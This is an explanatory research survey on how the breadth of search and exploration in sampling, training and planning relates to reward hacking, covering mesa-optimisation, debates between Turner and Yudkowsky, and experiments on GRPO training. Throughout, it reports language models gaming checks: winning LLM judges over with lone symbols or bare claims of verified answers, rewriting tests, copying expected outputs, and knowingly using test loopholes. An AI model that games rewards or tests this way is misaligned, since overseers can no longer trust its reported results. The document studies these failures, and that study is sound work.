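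*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) mentions unintentional reward hacking in another team's use of AlphaEvolve to design probes (small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity). The evolved probes also improved less on the final tests than the team had expected.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolutionary search, to look for better eviction policies. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has read, and an eviction policy decides which of them to discard when memory is limited. The evaluator accepted whatever results a program kept, without checking that they fitted the memory budget. The search found a change that made the program's eviction step do nothing. The researchers added the missing check, corrected the evolved programs and tested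 them again.

A second hack of the same kind appeared at iteration 1,264 of another run, this time in code that the researchers had meant to lock. They had marked which part of the program the language model was allowed to edit, but OpenEvolve didn't enforce the markers when the model submitted changes as edits to existing code, and the default prompt didn't mention them. The search could therefore change more of the program than the researchers had intended. They rejected the hacked program and instead reported the one from iteration 1,073, which the search had already discarded.

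## Whether training and planning are searches in this sense

In best-of-n and evolutionary search, a program outside the model keeps a list of candidates, scores them and compares the results. There is no such list when a neural network is trained, or when a model writes its answer in a single attempt. To apply the claim about wide search to either case, we need to know where, if anywhere, it involves comparing candidates.

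A search could happen while the system samples outputs, while training adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds), or while the trained model decides what to do. A "wider" search means something different in each case.

| Where the search happens | Candidates | What scores them | What could make it wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Finished answers or programs | A reward model, a judge or tests | More samples |
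| Training | Settings of the parameters | The reward on sampled responses | A larger network, or more varied responses |
| Planning inside the model | Possible courses of action | The model's own evaluation | More plans considered before acting |

The best-of-n experiments widened only the search over outputs, so their results may not carry over to the other two.

### A definition based on internal structure

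*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Learning algorithms qualify because they look for parameters that improve a score, and planning algorithms qualify too.

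Whether a system counts as searching under this definition depends on how it works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. A person searched earlier for a tool that would hold water. Similarly, training can optimise an image classifier for accuracy without the classifier optimising anything. If training produces a network that runs its own search, Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

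A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one used in training. Suppose the reward function gives an agent reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to look for red things. In a building with blue doors, it would plan efficient routes to red fire extinguishers instead of the doors. This isn't reward hacking, since reaching a fire extinguisher earns no reward. A wider internal search can therefore do harm even if the proxy has no errors.

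### Searching in advance or on the spot

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues measure the optimisation a task needs in bits, as Yudkowsky does, counting one bit each time the optimiser halves the set of policies still under consideration. They hypothesise that guaranteeing a given level of performance always takes some minimum number of halvings. Training can do this halving in advance by tuning the network's habits, or the network can do part of it at run time by searching for a good action.

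Their toy model has $N$ situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply $P$ bits in total. It uses $f(p)$ of them to produce a network that can add $p$ bits of its own in any situation, and divides the rest among the $N$ situations. Each situation therefore gets

$$\frac{P-f(p)}{N}+p$$

bits. For example, suppose training can supply 1,000 bits, and a network capable of a 20-bit search costs 400 of them. With 10 situations, habits alone provide 100 bits each, while the searching network provides only 60 + 20 = 80. With 100 situations, habits provide 10 bits each and the searching network provides 26. Varied tasks therefore favour networks that search for themselves. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable simplifications.

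If there is such a minimum, developers can't get strong performance without a lot of optimisation, and if they do less of it in one place, they have to do more elsewhere.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, thinks the word "optimiser" covers two different things. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he describes selection as a process that can try any option, get feedback on it and then try another, and in which only the final choice matters. His example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly proposes a solution, scores it and moves on.

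A controller follows only one course of action. A heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to steer, but it can't fly ten paths and keep the best, and each decision affects the choices available later. Because it takes only one path, its optimisation power is also harder to measure. We can compare the result of selection with a randomly chosen option, but for a missile we have to imagine the paths it could have taken and decide what it would have done without optimisation.

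Search and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller because it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible continuations. Demski says this is the best way we know to build powerful controllers. He doesn't formally define the distinction, and suggests it may be better for distinguishing ways of analysing a system than kinds of system.

Best-of-n is selection. A coding agent that can undo its edits is also doing selection, at least until it submits something. An agent that sends emails or spends money is closer to control, because its experiments have real consequences.

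A controller can satisfy a bad measure without comparing any candidates. A thermostat with its sensor next to a radiator will keep the sensor at 20°C and leave the rest of the room cold. Breadth of search can't explain this failure, because the thermostat compares no candidates. The claim about wide search applies only to whatever process designed such a system.

### Gradient descent and random sampling

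Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeats from the new position. This differs from drawing networks at random and keeping the best.

David Manheim, co-author of the paper on types of Goodhart's law, argued that Yudkowsky's measure is hard to use in practice because it needs a ranking of all possible states, while gradient descent looks only at the area around its current position. One optimiser might explore a small region in great detail and miss a much better region that a cruder optimiser finds. Manheim considered the cruder one more powerful but didn't know how to express this in the measure. Demski replied that the measure still basically made sense, and that the mistake was to think of optimisation as random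 search. Manheim agreed that the definition was correct in theory.

Bits may still be a useful measure of search in training, even though random search is a poor model of how training works. One participant in the forum discussion *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart* guessed that gradient descent can supply between thousands and trillions of bits when it trains an image classifier, compared with about 14 for best-of-60,000. Random sampling would need about $10^{301}$ draws to reach even 1,000 bits. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because best-of-60,000 starts from a language model's responses and gradient descent starts from untrained networks, but no realistic number of random samples could replace a training run.

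Scott Garrabrant, who started the discussion, asked whether random sampling and local search are equally safe when they reach the same proxy score. Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a collaborator tested this on a toy problem. They used a small neural network as the true reward and trained a second network, the proxy, to imitate it from 50 examples. They scored a million random points with the proxy, then moved the same points for 50 steps in whatever direction raised the proxy score. Among points with equal proxy scores, the moved points had a lower true reward than the random ones.

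They then trained the proxy to match the slope of the true reward at the example points instead of its value. The result reversed, and the moved points had a higher true reward. In a separate check, taking the best of 100 random points each time made no difference at a given proxy score, because once a point's score is known, selecting on that score adds no information about the point. So the effect of gradient descent depended on how the proxy was trained, not just on breadth.

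Another participant compared local search to rain falling on the United States. The water is much more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, even though Death Valley is lower, because much more land drains into the Mississippi. Local search might likewise favour genuine rocket designs over designs that trick a human judge, since a working rocket probably resembles many rockets that almost work. But local search could also find errors in the proxy that random sampling would rarely land on. If those errors form narrow peaks with wide slopes around them, gradient descent will climb the peaks.

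Training can more easily reach an exploit that earns more reward as it is built up than one that works only when complete. The lookup-table compiler is of the first kind, since a table that covers half the visible tests passes half of them. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that local search may never find a mesa-optimiser if most of its algorithm must be in place before it improves performance.

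### Plans that fool their evaluator

It is easiest to argue that wide search is dangerous when an agent considers every possible plan and picks the one with the highest score. Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* that if the goal leaves out some of what people care about, the highest-scoring solution is likely to be an extreme one that they wouldn't want. Forbidding that solution doesn't help much, because the best remaining one will probably be extreme too. He calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. Similarly, when a government bans a profitable practice, people sometimes switch to a version that is barely legal.

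The argument assumes that human values are complex. If a short formula could capture them completely, the plan that scored highest on that formula would be the one people wanted.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. An AI has to find a plan for producing diamonds. A panel of people with enhanced abilities spends 5,000 years thinking about each plan and writes down how many diamonds the plan would produce. With 10 possible commands at each of 100 steps, there are $10^{100}$ plans. Turner expects that some long sequence of commands would impair the panel's thinking and make it write down an enormous number. An AI that picks the highest-scoring plan would choose that sequence.

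One critic replied that the panel could spend most of the 5,000 years making itself harder to manipulate, and could refuse to score any plan it still couldn't judge safely. Turner answered that this works only if the panel's procedure gives a sound result for every possible plan.

Turner draws a different lesson than Yudkowsky does. He thinks developers shouldn't build agents whose aim is to get a high score from an evaluator, because one part of the system then works to trick another. He compares a child who values working hard with one who wants his mental model of his mother to rate his plans highly. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that plans involving the teacher get better ratings. The first child has no reason to look for such plans.

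This doesn't rule out comparing options. Turner says that he rarely considers more than about three plans, and that choosing the most enjoyable of five ways to spend a day with his brother doesn't make him an agent that maximises an evaluator. The plans that occur to him are already sensible because of his knowledge and habits. He also expects a thoughtful agent to avoid lines of thought that would corrupt its judgement.

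Critics doubted that this removes the problem. One pointed out that an agent still picks the best of the plans it considers, and that people regularly talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies despite considering very few plans. An AI as capable as a society might have to search as much as a society does, with as many chances to go wrong. The same critic worried that cautious agents would lose out to agents that search harder. Turner accepted that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed, but thought that searching every plan was wasteful as well as dangerous, so it wouldn't give an agent an advantage.

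Yudkowsky's argument concerns an agent that considers every possible plan and picks the one rated highest. In Turner's alternative, the agent still selects among plans, but its experience determines which plans it considers. Yudkowsky and Turner therefore disagree less about exhaustive search than about whether capable agents will resemble it. Even for exhaustive search, Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the evaluator making huge errors on some plans, since independent, normally distributed errors wouldn't make a larger pool of plans harmful.

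The robot with the faulty simulator is a modest example of such a planner, and its search helped slightly on average. That result is weak evidence about planners that can generate arbitrary plans, but it shows that choosing the plan that a flawed evaluator scores highest isn't always harmful.

### Whether training makes a model seek reward

An agent might still try to maximise a score if training taught it to want the score. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't teach this by default. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. His argument is about policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without learning a model of the environment.

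Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot has never acted to get the button pressed, the presses can't strengthen that motive. The robot might later learn that pressing the button would make it more likely to press it again, but a robot that cares about tidying has no reason to want that.

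Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Another objection is that training selects agents for high reward and so should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people aim to do that. Selection for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking the goal and red objects as much as seeking reward.

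One critic replied that those motives lead to different actions as soon as the reward is imperfect. A policy that takes whatever action it expects to be rewarded will get more reward than one that tries to do the task, which is a good reason to expect gradient descent to favour it. The critic didn't think this needed special exploration, because ordinary training already contains cases where doing the task doesn't earn the most reward.

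Turner responded with the example of an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. A blueberry worth 100 lies at the end of a maze. If the agent understands that eating the blueberry would change what it wants, it may avoid the maze to protect its interest in raspberries, so training never reinforces blueberry-seeking. Another commenter objected that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it could also predict the reward, and would probably go for the blueberry. Whether it would depends on whether its plans aim at predicted reward or at values it learned earlier, which is the original disagreement.

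*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Redwood Research, 2025) treats reward-seeking, almost arbitrary long-term goals, and a mixture of learned habits as rival hypotheses, each justified because it can lead to behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. High reward in training is therefore poor evidence for any one of them.

Reward hacking doesn't require a reward-seeking model. If a coding model happens to edit its test file and gets a reward, training makes that edit more likely. On Turner's account, breadth therefore depends on which behaviours the policy tries during training. If his critics are right, a model could also learn to look for rewarded shortcuts in general, and then find new ones in tasks that weren't in its training.

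*Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (Raymond Douglas, 2026) draws a related distinction between behaviour selected because it achieved an outcome and behaviour guided by predictions of how to achieve it. Most real cases mix the two. A model that edits test files only because doing so was rewarded may do nothing unusual when there is no test file, whereas a model that predicts what the scorer will accept could look for another weakness.

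### Whether trained models contain a search

A model must be able to generate and evaluate plans to find new exploits by planning. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may favour this ability because a search procedure can be shorter than the list of rules it replaces. For example, a general program for solving mazes might be shorter than a complete set of directions through one large maze. A training algorithm with a strong enough preference for short programs could therefore produce the general maze-solver even if it trained on only that maze.

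The forum post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) replies that gradient descent does not favor short programs. It adjusts a network with a fixed amount of computation and memory, and searching uses up both. The network might perform better by using them for a large collection of rules of thumb. Human programmers like short programs because they save programmers time, so programmers may overestimate how often training will produce inner search. Hubinger and colleagues also expect a penalty on running time to discourage inner search.

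Game-playing systems suggest that both designs can work. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, considers tens of thousands of positions before choosing a move when it uses its built-in search. The post's author thinks AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft at a very high level, probably doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. However, AlphaZero's programmers wrote its search, so AlphaZero isn't evidence that training would produce one.

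The post makes an exception for tasks such as random mazes, where there are few regularities to learn and searching may be the only good method. John Wentworth disagreed with its general conclusion, partly because many problem-solving tricks work across a wide range of tasks, so a general search takes much less effort than trying every option. He also used "search" more broadly, for any general method that takes an objective and returns a good solution. A person who solves a problem by analogy may compare only a few dozen possibilities. This counts as search in Wentworth's sense but hardly at all in the post's, because only the post's sense involves a breadth of candidates.

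The argument from limited computation is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The post's example is a network with at most 50 sequential steps, but a reasoning model can store intermediate results in its text and continue for thousands of words. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that the ability to save and recall information would favour internal search, because it gives a network more time to compute. A reasoning model can list several plans, predict how each would score and choose one, even if no single pass through the network contains a search. Longer reasoning can then widen the search without sampling more final answers, and the extra plans may include exploits that training never rewarded.

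## How exploration in training decides which exploits are learned

Reinforcement learning can't reward an exploit that the policy never tries, a premise Turner's argument about reinforcement relied on. The breadth of search during training therefore limits which exploits training can reinforce.

### How one sample becomes a habit

Most experiments on this question use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. At each step, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the scorer gives each one a reward. GRPO then compares each response with the others in its group. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, gives the comparison as

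$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. The result is the response's advantage. The algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and responses with a negative advantage less probable.

GRPO estimates the expected reward by averaging the rewards of a group of responses to the same prompt, whereas some other algorithms train a second network to predict it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO therefore often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods.

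Suppose a policy answers a difficult mathematics problem eight times. The judge rejects seven wrong answers but mistakenly accepts the eighth response, a single opening brace. The brace gets an advantage of 2.47, and each of the other responses gets −0.35. The update makes the brace more likely, so it will probably appear more often in later groups and earn more reward there. If the eighth response had been another wrong answer that the judge rejected, every reward and advantage would have been zero, and the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

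Training computes advantages only for the responses that the policy samples, so the update doesn't act directly on any others. Their probabilities can still change, because all responses depend on the same parameters and reinforcing one can make similar ones more likely.

### Predicting which loophole comes first

Lyu and colleagues used this reasoning to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. If the policy writes $N$ responses per training step, produces a certain pattern with probability $p$, and the judge wrongly accepts that pattern with probability $a$, then the pattern is rewarded $N\times p\times a$ times per step on average. They called this the pattern's exposure and predicted that the pattern with the highest exposure would take over first.

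They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. They looked for 14 kinds of worthless response, including lone symbols, random characters, instructions to the grader and bare claims that the answer was correct. Each run lasted 300 steps, and each step used 256 responses, eight for each of 32 prompts.

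The model hardly ever wrote such responses by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 samples matched any of the 14 patterns, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers trained three versions of the model and gave each pattern a different share in each version. This let them separate the effect of how often the model produces a pattern from that of how often the judge accepts it.

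Before training, they measured both rates and recorded the exposures. They then ran 33 training runs with planted patterns, using seven different judges, and three control runs without them. They tested the policy every ten steps. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In just six of those runs, that pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often, and in just two it was the one the policy produced most often.

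The acceptance rate was a better guide to whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one about 97% of the time, compared with about 94% for the acceptance rate. A judge's overall accuracy did not predict this. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers and another was 93.3% accurate, yet the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate judge in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

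Doubling a pattern's exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before it took over. Each exploited pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time it took over, which suggests that a takeover needs a few hundred. In these runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over within 300 steps.

All three runs with planted patterns showed exploitation, and none of the three matching controls did. This is good evidence that planting the patterns caused the exploitation, though the controls might also have shown it in longer runs. If the relation between exposure and timing held far outside the range of the data, an exposure of 0.03 would lead to a takeover after about 10,000 steps.

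### An example with two patterns

In the main runs, Lyu and colleagues planted so many patterns that worthless strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. They therefore did six more runs, each with just two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In one of these six, one pattern was a claim that the model's "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer, and the other was a claim, with no working shown, that certain theorems proved it.

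| Pattern | Share of policy's responses | Judge's acceptance rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to algorithms | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Appeal to theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

In each step of 256 responses, the policy appealed to algorithms about 5.5 times and earned about 3.3 rewards for it. The judge accepted appeals to theorems far more readily, but the policy made only about 1.5 of them per step, so they earned fewer rewards. Someone who tested only the judge would have expected the policy to exploit appeals to theorems first.

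The researchers predicted that the appeal to algorithms would take over at around step 82, with a range of 44 to 153, and it took over at step 60. In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure came first, within the predicted range. Each takeover came somewhat before the central estimate, probably because the patterns became more common during training and so accumulated rewards faster than their starting exposures implied.

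These predictions were unusually successful, but they covered a narrow case. All the runs used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the main runs started from only three fine-tuned versions of it. The researchers also knew which patterns to look for because they had planted them. A larger model might find an exploit that nobody had thought to measure.

### Why the policy exploited only hard problems

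Lyu and colleagues paired 12 runs on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, with runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. The policy learned to exploit judges in seven of the 12 hard runs and in none of the easy ones, although some patterns in the easy runs had exposures as high as 9.4.

The judges weren't stricter on easy problems. They accepted 14.7% of the worthless responses in both sets. The difference probably comes from GRPO's comparison within groups. If a share $q$ of a group of eight earns a reward, the advantage of each rewarded response is

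$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Early in training, the judges that the policy could exploit accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems, which gave each rewarded response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted nearly two thirds of responses to easy problems, where the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

A pattern must also score above the group's average for training to reinforce it. If a judge accepts the appeal to algorithms 61% of the time but accepts only 21% of responses overall, training will tend to reinforce the appeal. If the judge accepts 64% of responses overall, the appeal does slightly worse than average, and training will tend to discourage it. So an exploit can be common and often successful without spreading, if honest attempts succeed even more often.

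The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only explanation. But the result fits the group comparison well, and a score that accounts for the average advantage distinguished exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did.

### Takeovers and closed loopholes

Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, so it predicts the first exploit learned but is a poor predictor of the last. When the researchers repeated the two-pattern example with a different random seed, the appeal to algorithms took over at step 50, but the appeal to theorems took over at step 70 and had replaced it by the end. Once most responses in a group appeal to algorithms, the group's acceptance rate is close to 61%, so a pattern with a 90% acceptance rate can still beat the group average.

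In the original run, exploration was narrow and the policy had stopped producing the theorem claim by that stage, so it kept using the less reliable exploit. Continued exploration in the other run helped the policy find a more reliable exploit, though neither was useful as mathematics.

In each of four further runs, Lyu and colleagues closed a loophole by making the judge always reject one pattern, but the policy exploited another pattern instead. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had previously won, exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

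*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports the same shift from one exploit to another in coding. The researchers used GRPO to train models on programming problems whose incomplete tests had three known weaknesses. For example, a program could return an object that would compare as equal to whatever the test checked it against. When the researchers blocked some of these weaknesses, the models switched to the ones that remained.

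As one 14-billion-parameter model trained, the share of its programs that passed the complete tests rose to 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while 86% passed the flawed tests. At step 40, the model wrote in its reasoning that the equality trick was a legitimate solution. By step 140, it wrote that the trick didn't solve the problem, but used it anyway because the tests would accept it.

Language models scored how well the trained model could reason about such weaknesses. These scores rose before the model hacked regularly, and they helped forecast later hacking while it was still rare. Training on the complete tests suppressed the hacking, but the hacking came back quickly when the researchers returned to the flawed tests. A model that learns to reason about its tests can therefore start sampling exploits much more often than it did at first, and a measure based on its initial behavior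 would miss this.

### Where the first samples come from

Lyu and colleagues planted their patterns deliberately, but Khalifa and colleagues used a more natural source, the hacks among o4-mini's solutions to number puzzles. They wanted to know whether other models would learn to hack from training data in which only 1.2% of the examples were hacks.

They first trained eight open models on the puzzle with GRPO alone. Two learned to hack, while the other six became better at solving it. When the researchers first fine-tuned the resistant models on o4-mini's solutions, several went from hacking rates near zero to hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, more than 96% of one model's responses were hacks. The same examples weren't enough to make Llama 3.1 8B hack, and its rate remained near zero.

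The researchers then removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, about 190 examples out of 15,600, and repeated the rest of the training with the model that had hacked the most. This time it hardly ever hacked, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles correctly. The flawed test and the reinforcement learning were the same as before, so this is strong evidence that the removed examples had led that model to hack.

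Researchers built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Three small models generally started hacking sooner when the share of hacks was higher. One ended up hacking at about the same high rate whatever the share, while the other two hacked less in the end when only 5% of the examples were hacks.

The examples may also have influenced which exploit the models learned. The model that hacked the most almost always rewrote the test so that it passed. Another model, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach and never edited the test. But these were different models of different sizes, so the training data may not be the only reason their exploits differed.

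The habit also spread to HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems with a different loophole. Before training on the puzzle, the heavily hacking model cheated in 3% of the HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests. After training, it cheated in 38%, according to an LLM monitor. It did so by copying expected answers into its code, which the puzzle had never rewarded. This gives some support to Turner's critics, who think a model can learn to look for rewarded shortcuts in general.

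Using CATCH, a 2026 testbed of coding tasks with deliberate loopholes, Lyu and colleagues report that a model's initial tendency to use an exploit and the difficulty of earning reward both affect when hacking begins.

### Whether more samples make hacking more likely

If exposure determines when a policy starts to hack, larger batches might increase the risk, because doubling the number of responses per step by definition doubles every pattern's exposure. Lyu and colleagues did not test this inference, since they used 256 responses per step in every run.

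Doubling the batch size might not make exploitation begin sooner. A larger batch contains more legitimate successes as well as more exploits, and training algorithms usually average over the batch, so the balance between the two might stay the same. Exploitation would then begin at about the same training step, but after twice as many samples.

The argument is more convincing for very rare exploits. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given response has about a 7% chance of appearing at least once among the 76,800 responses of a 300-step run. With ten times as many responses, the chance is 54%. Even then, one appearance may have little effect if the exploit must be rewarded hundreds of times before it takes over.

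### Four ways to spend 60 attempts

The number of samples is also a poor guide to where a search goes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared four search methods with 60 attempts each per task. Its benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated systems of rules. Thirty-two reproduce real regulations as they stood before known loopholes were closed. The other 40 are invented and contain planted loopholes, and half of these invented systems are set in fictional worlds.

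A language model reads the rules and the scoring system, then writes a plan for getting a high score, without being prompted to look for loopholes. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out which actions the plan involves and how many points they would earn. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against the exploit, and later plans that break the new rule get no reward.

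In reinforcement learning, the model updates its parameters after every six plans. Iterative prompting shows the model the same growing list of rules but does not update its parameters. Evolutionary prompting combines and alters the best plans found so far. Best-of-n draws all 60 plans at once from the original model, without feedback about closed loopholes. The table gives the share of known loopholes that each method found.

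| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Best-of-n | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Iterative prompting | 43% | 46% | 51% |

All four methods had the same sampled breadth, so the number of attempts can't explain the differences. On real regulations, reinforcement learning found 18 percentage points more of the known loopholes than iterative prompting, even though the model could see the new rules in both cases. This suggests changing the parameters helped the search reach plans the original model was unlikely to write. The comparison with best-of-n is harder to interpret because best-of-n had no feedback.

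Reinforcement learning wasn't always better at finding exploits. It did slightly worse than evolutionary prompting on the invented regulations, and best-of-n found the most loopholes in the fictional worlds. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the planted loopholes, which each search exhausted quickly, whereas real regulations had several weaknesses to find one after another.

Counting plans also doesn't measure how many loopholes each plan uses. In a task about airline tickets, one plan was to book a cheap flight with a connection, skip the last leg, and carry only hand luggage so that no suitcase would go on to the final destination. With its other tricks, the plan matched nine of the ten loopholes on the list. It added more risk than fifty-nine ordinary travel plans would have, even though those would have raised the count far more.

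Liu and colleagues also varied diversity with the number of attempts fixed by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely words. On three sets of real regulations, reinforcement learning found an average of 57% of the known loopholes at a temperature of 0.3, 70% at the usual setting of 1.0, and 80% at 1.5. This is fairly direct evidence that more varied exploration during training uncovers more exploits. However, other training changes that left the temperature at 1.0 gave averages between 63% and 73%, so some of the difference may be chance.

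SocioHack also pushes the policy to keep finding new loopholes by closing old ones and giving extra reward for beating the previous best score. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such mechanism, and in the experiments with flawed judges, one exploit usually displaced the others. The 61% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many loopholes a normal training run would discover.

The measurements depend heavily on Gemini 3 Flash, which simulated the results, wrote the new rules and decided whether a plan matched a known loophole. In a check of 100 of these matching decisions, it agreed with the final human label in 93 cases, although the first two human annotators agreed in only 83. People also accepted about 90% of a sample of its decisions about which actions a plan involved. These checks support the comparison between methods, but they can't show whether the plans would work in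 the real world. The real loopholes were public knowledge, so the model may have already learned some of them in its original training.

### Two DeepSeek models with different training

Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests that heavy reinforcement learning may make models more likely to hack on new tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and were first trained on the same text. V3 then learned mainly from examples of good responses, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. On the Reward Hacking Benchmark, which gives agents realistic multi-step computer tasks, V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

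R1-Zero also hacked more in each of the benchmark's four groups of tasks. I give these separate figures less weight because the reported rates for V3, between 0.4% and 0.8%, are lower than a single exploit would produce. Each group had ten instances of six steps, so one exploit would be about 1.7% of the steps.

Both models hacked more on harder versions of the tasks, at rates of 3.9% for V3 and 22.3% for R1-Zero. The harder versions had the same exploits available, but honest solutions took more work. This resembles the finding that policies exploited judges only on hard problems, although Thaman tested finished models and did no training.

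Thaman doesn't claim that the comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways. For instance, V3's examples may have taught it to follow instructions more carefully, which could have discouraged hacking. The benchmark also contains no information about what R1-Zero tried during training. It may have found and practised similar exploits, or it may have learned to pursue a result by whatever method seemed easiest.

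## When too little exploration causes reward hacking

A system can also hack because it explored too little. If the first thing that earns a reward is a trick, training may turn it into a habit before the policy has tried to do the task properly. More exploration would then reduce the risk, as long as doing the task properly earns more proxy reward than the trick.

### Scores that point the wrong way

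Suppose a coding agent is revising a program to pass ten tests, and it keeps a revision only if the score goes up. The current program contains stored answers to six of the tests, so it scores 60%. A genuine solution would score 100%, but it takes three changes, and the program passes fewer than six tests until all three are in place. The agent therefore rejects each change when it tries it. The current program is a local optimum, meaning every small change lowers the score even though a much better program exists.

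If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of making the next correct change, an agent that kept its partial progress would finish in about 30 attempts on average. An agent that rejects partial progress has to make all three changes at once, so it would need about 1,000 attempts on average. After 200 attempts, that agent would still have the stored answers 82% of the time.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive when following the score is unlikely to lead to the goal in a reasonable time. They compare it to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart looks like the way out but doesn't work, and you have to start by pushing them together. They think the objective is often at fault rather than the search algorithm, and that ambitious goals are more likely to make a problem deceptive.

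A deceptive score can still rank the intended behaviour first. In the coding example, the tests give the genuine solution the highest score, and their scores are misleading only for the programs the agent tries on the way to it.

### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

The standard test case is a maze. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes a version in which a simulated robot can sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. If the score is closeness to the goal, a robot stuck in a dead end near the goal scores higher than one that has started on the long way round. Evolution then discards the second robot, although its route is the one that leads to the goal.

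Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the score. It keeps an archive of earlier behaviours and favours candidates that behave differently from them. The behaviour can be as simple as the robot's final position, as in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026). A student paper, *NOVELEAT*, gives the novelty of a candidate $x$ as its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$:

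$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Under novelty search, a robot that ends up in the same dead end as many earlier robots gets almost no reward. The search therefore moves on to places that earlier robots haven't reached, and it eventually finds the goal. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search solved their maze in significantly fewer evaluations than a search guided by the objective. It also produced two-legged robots that walked farther, even though it never rewarded distance.

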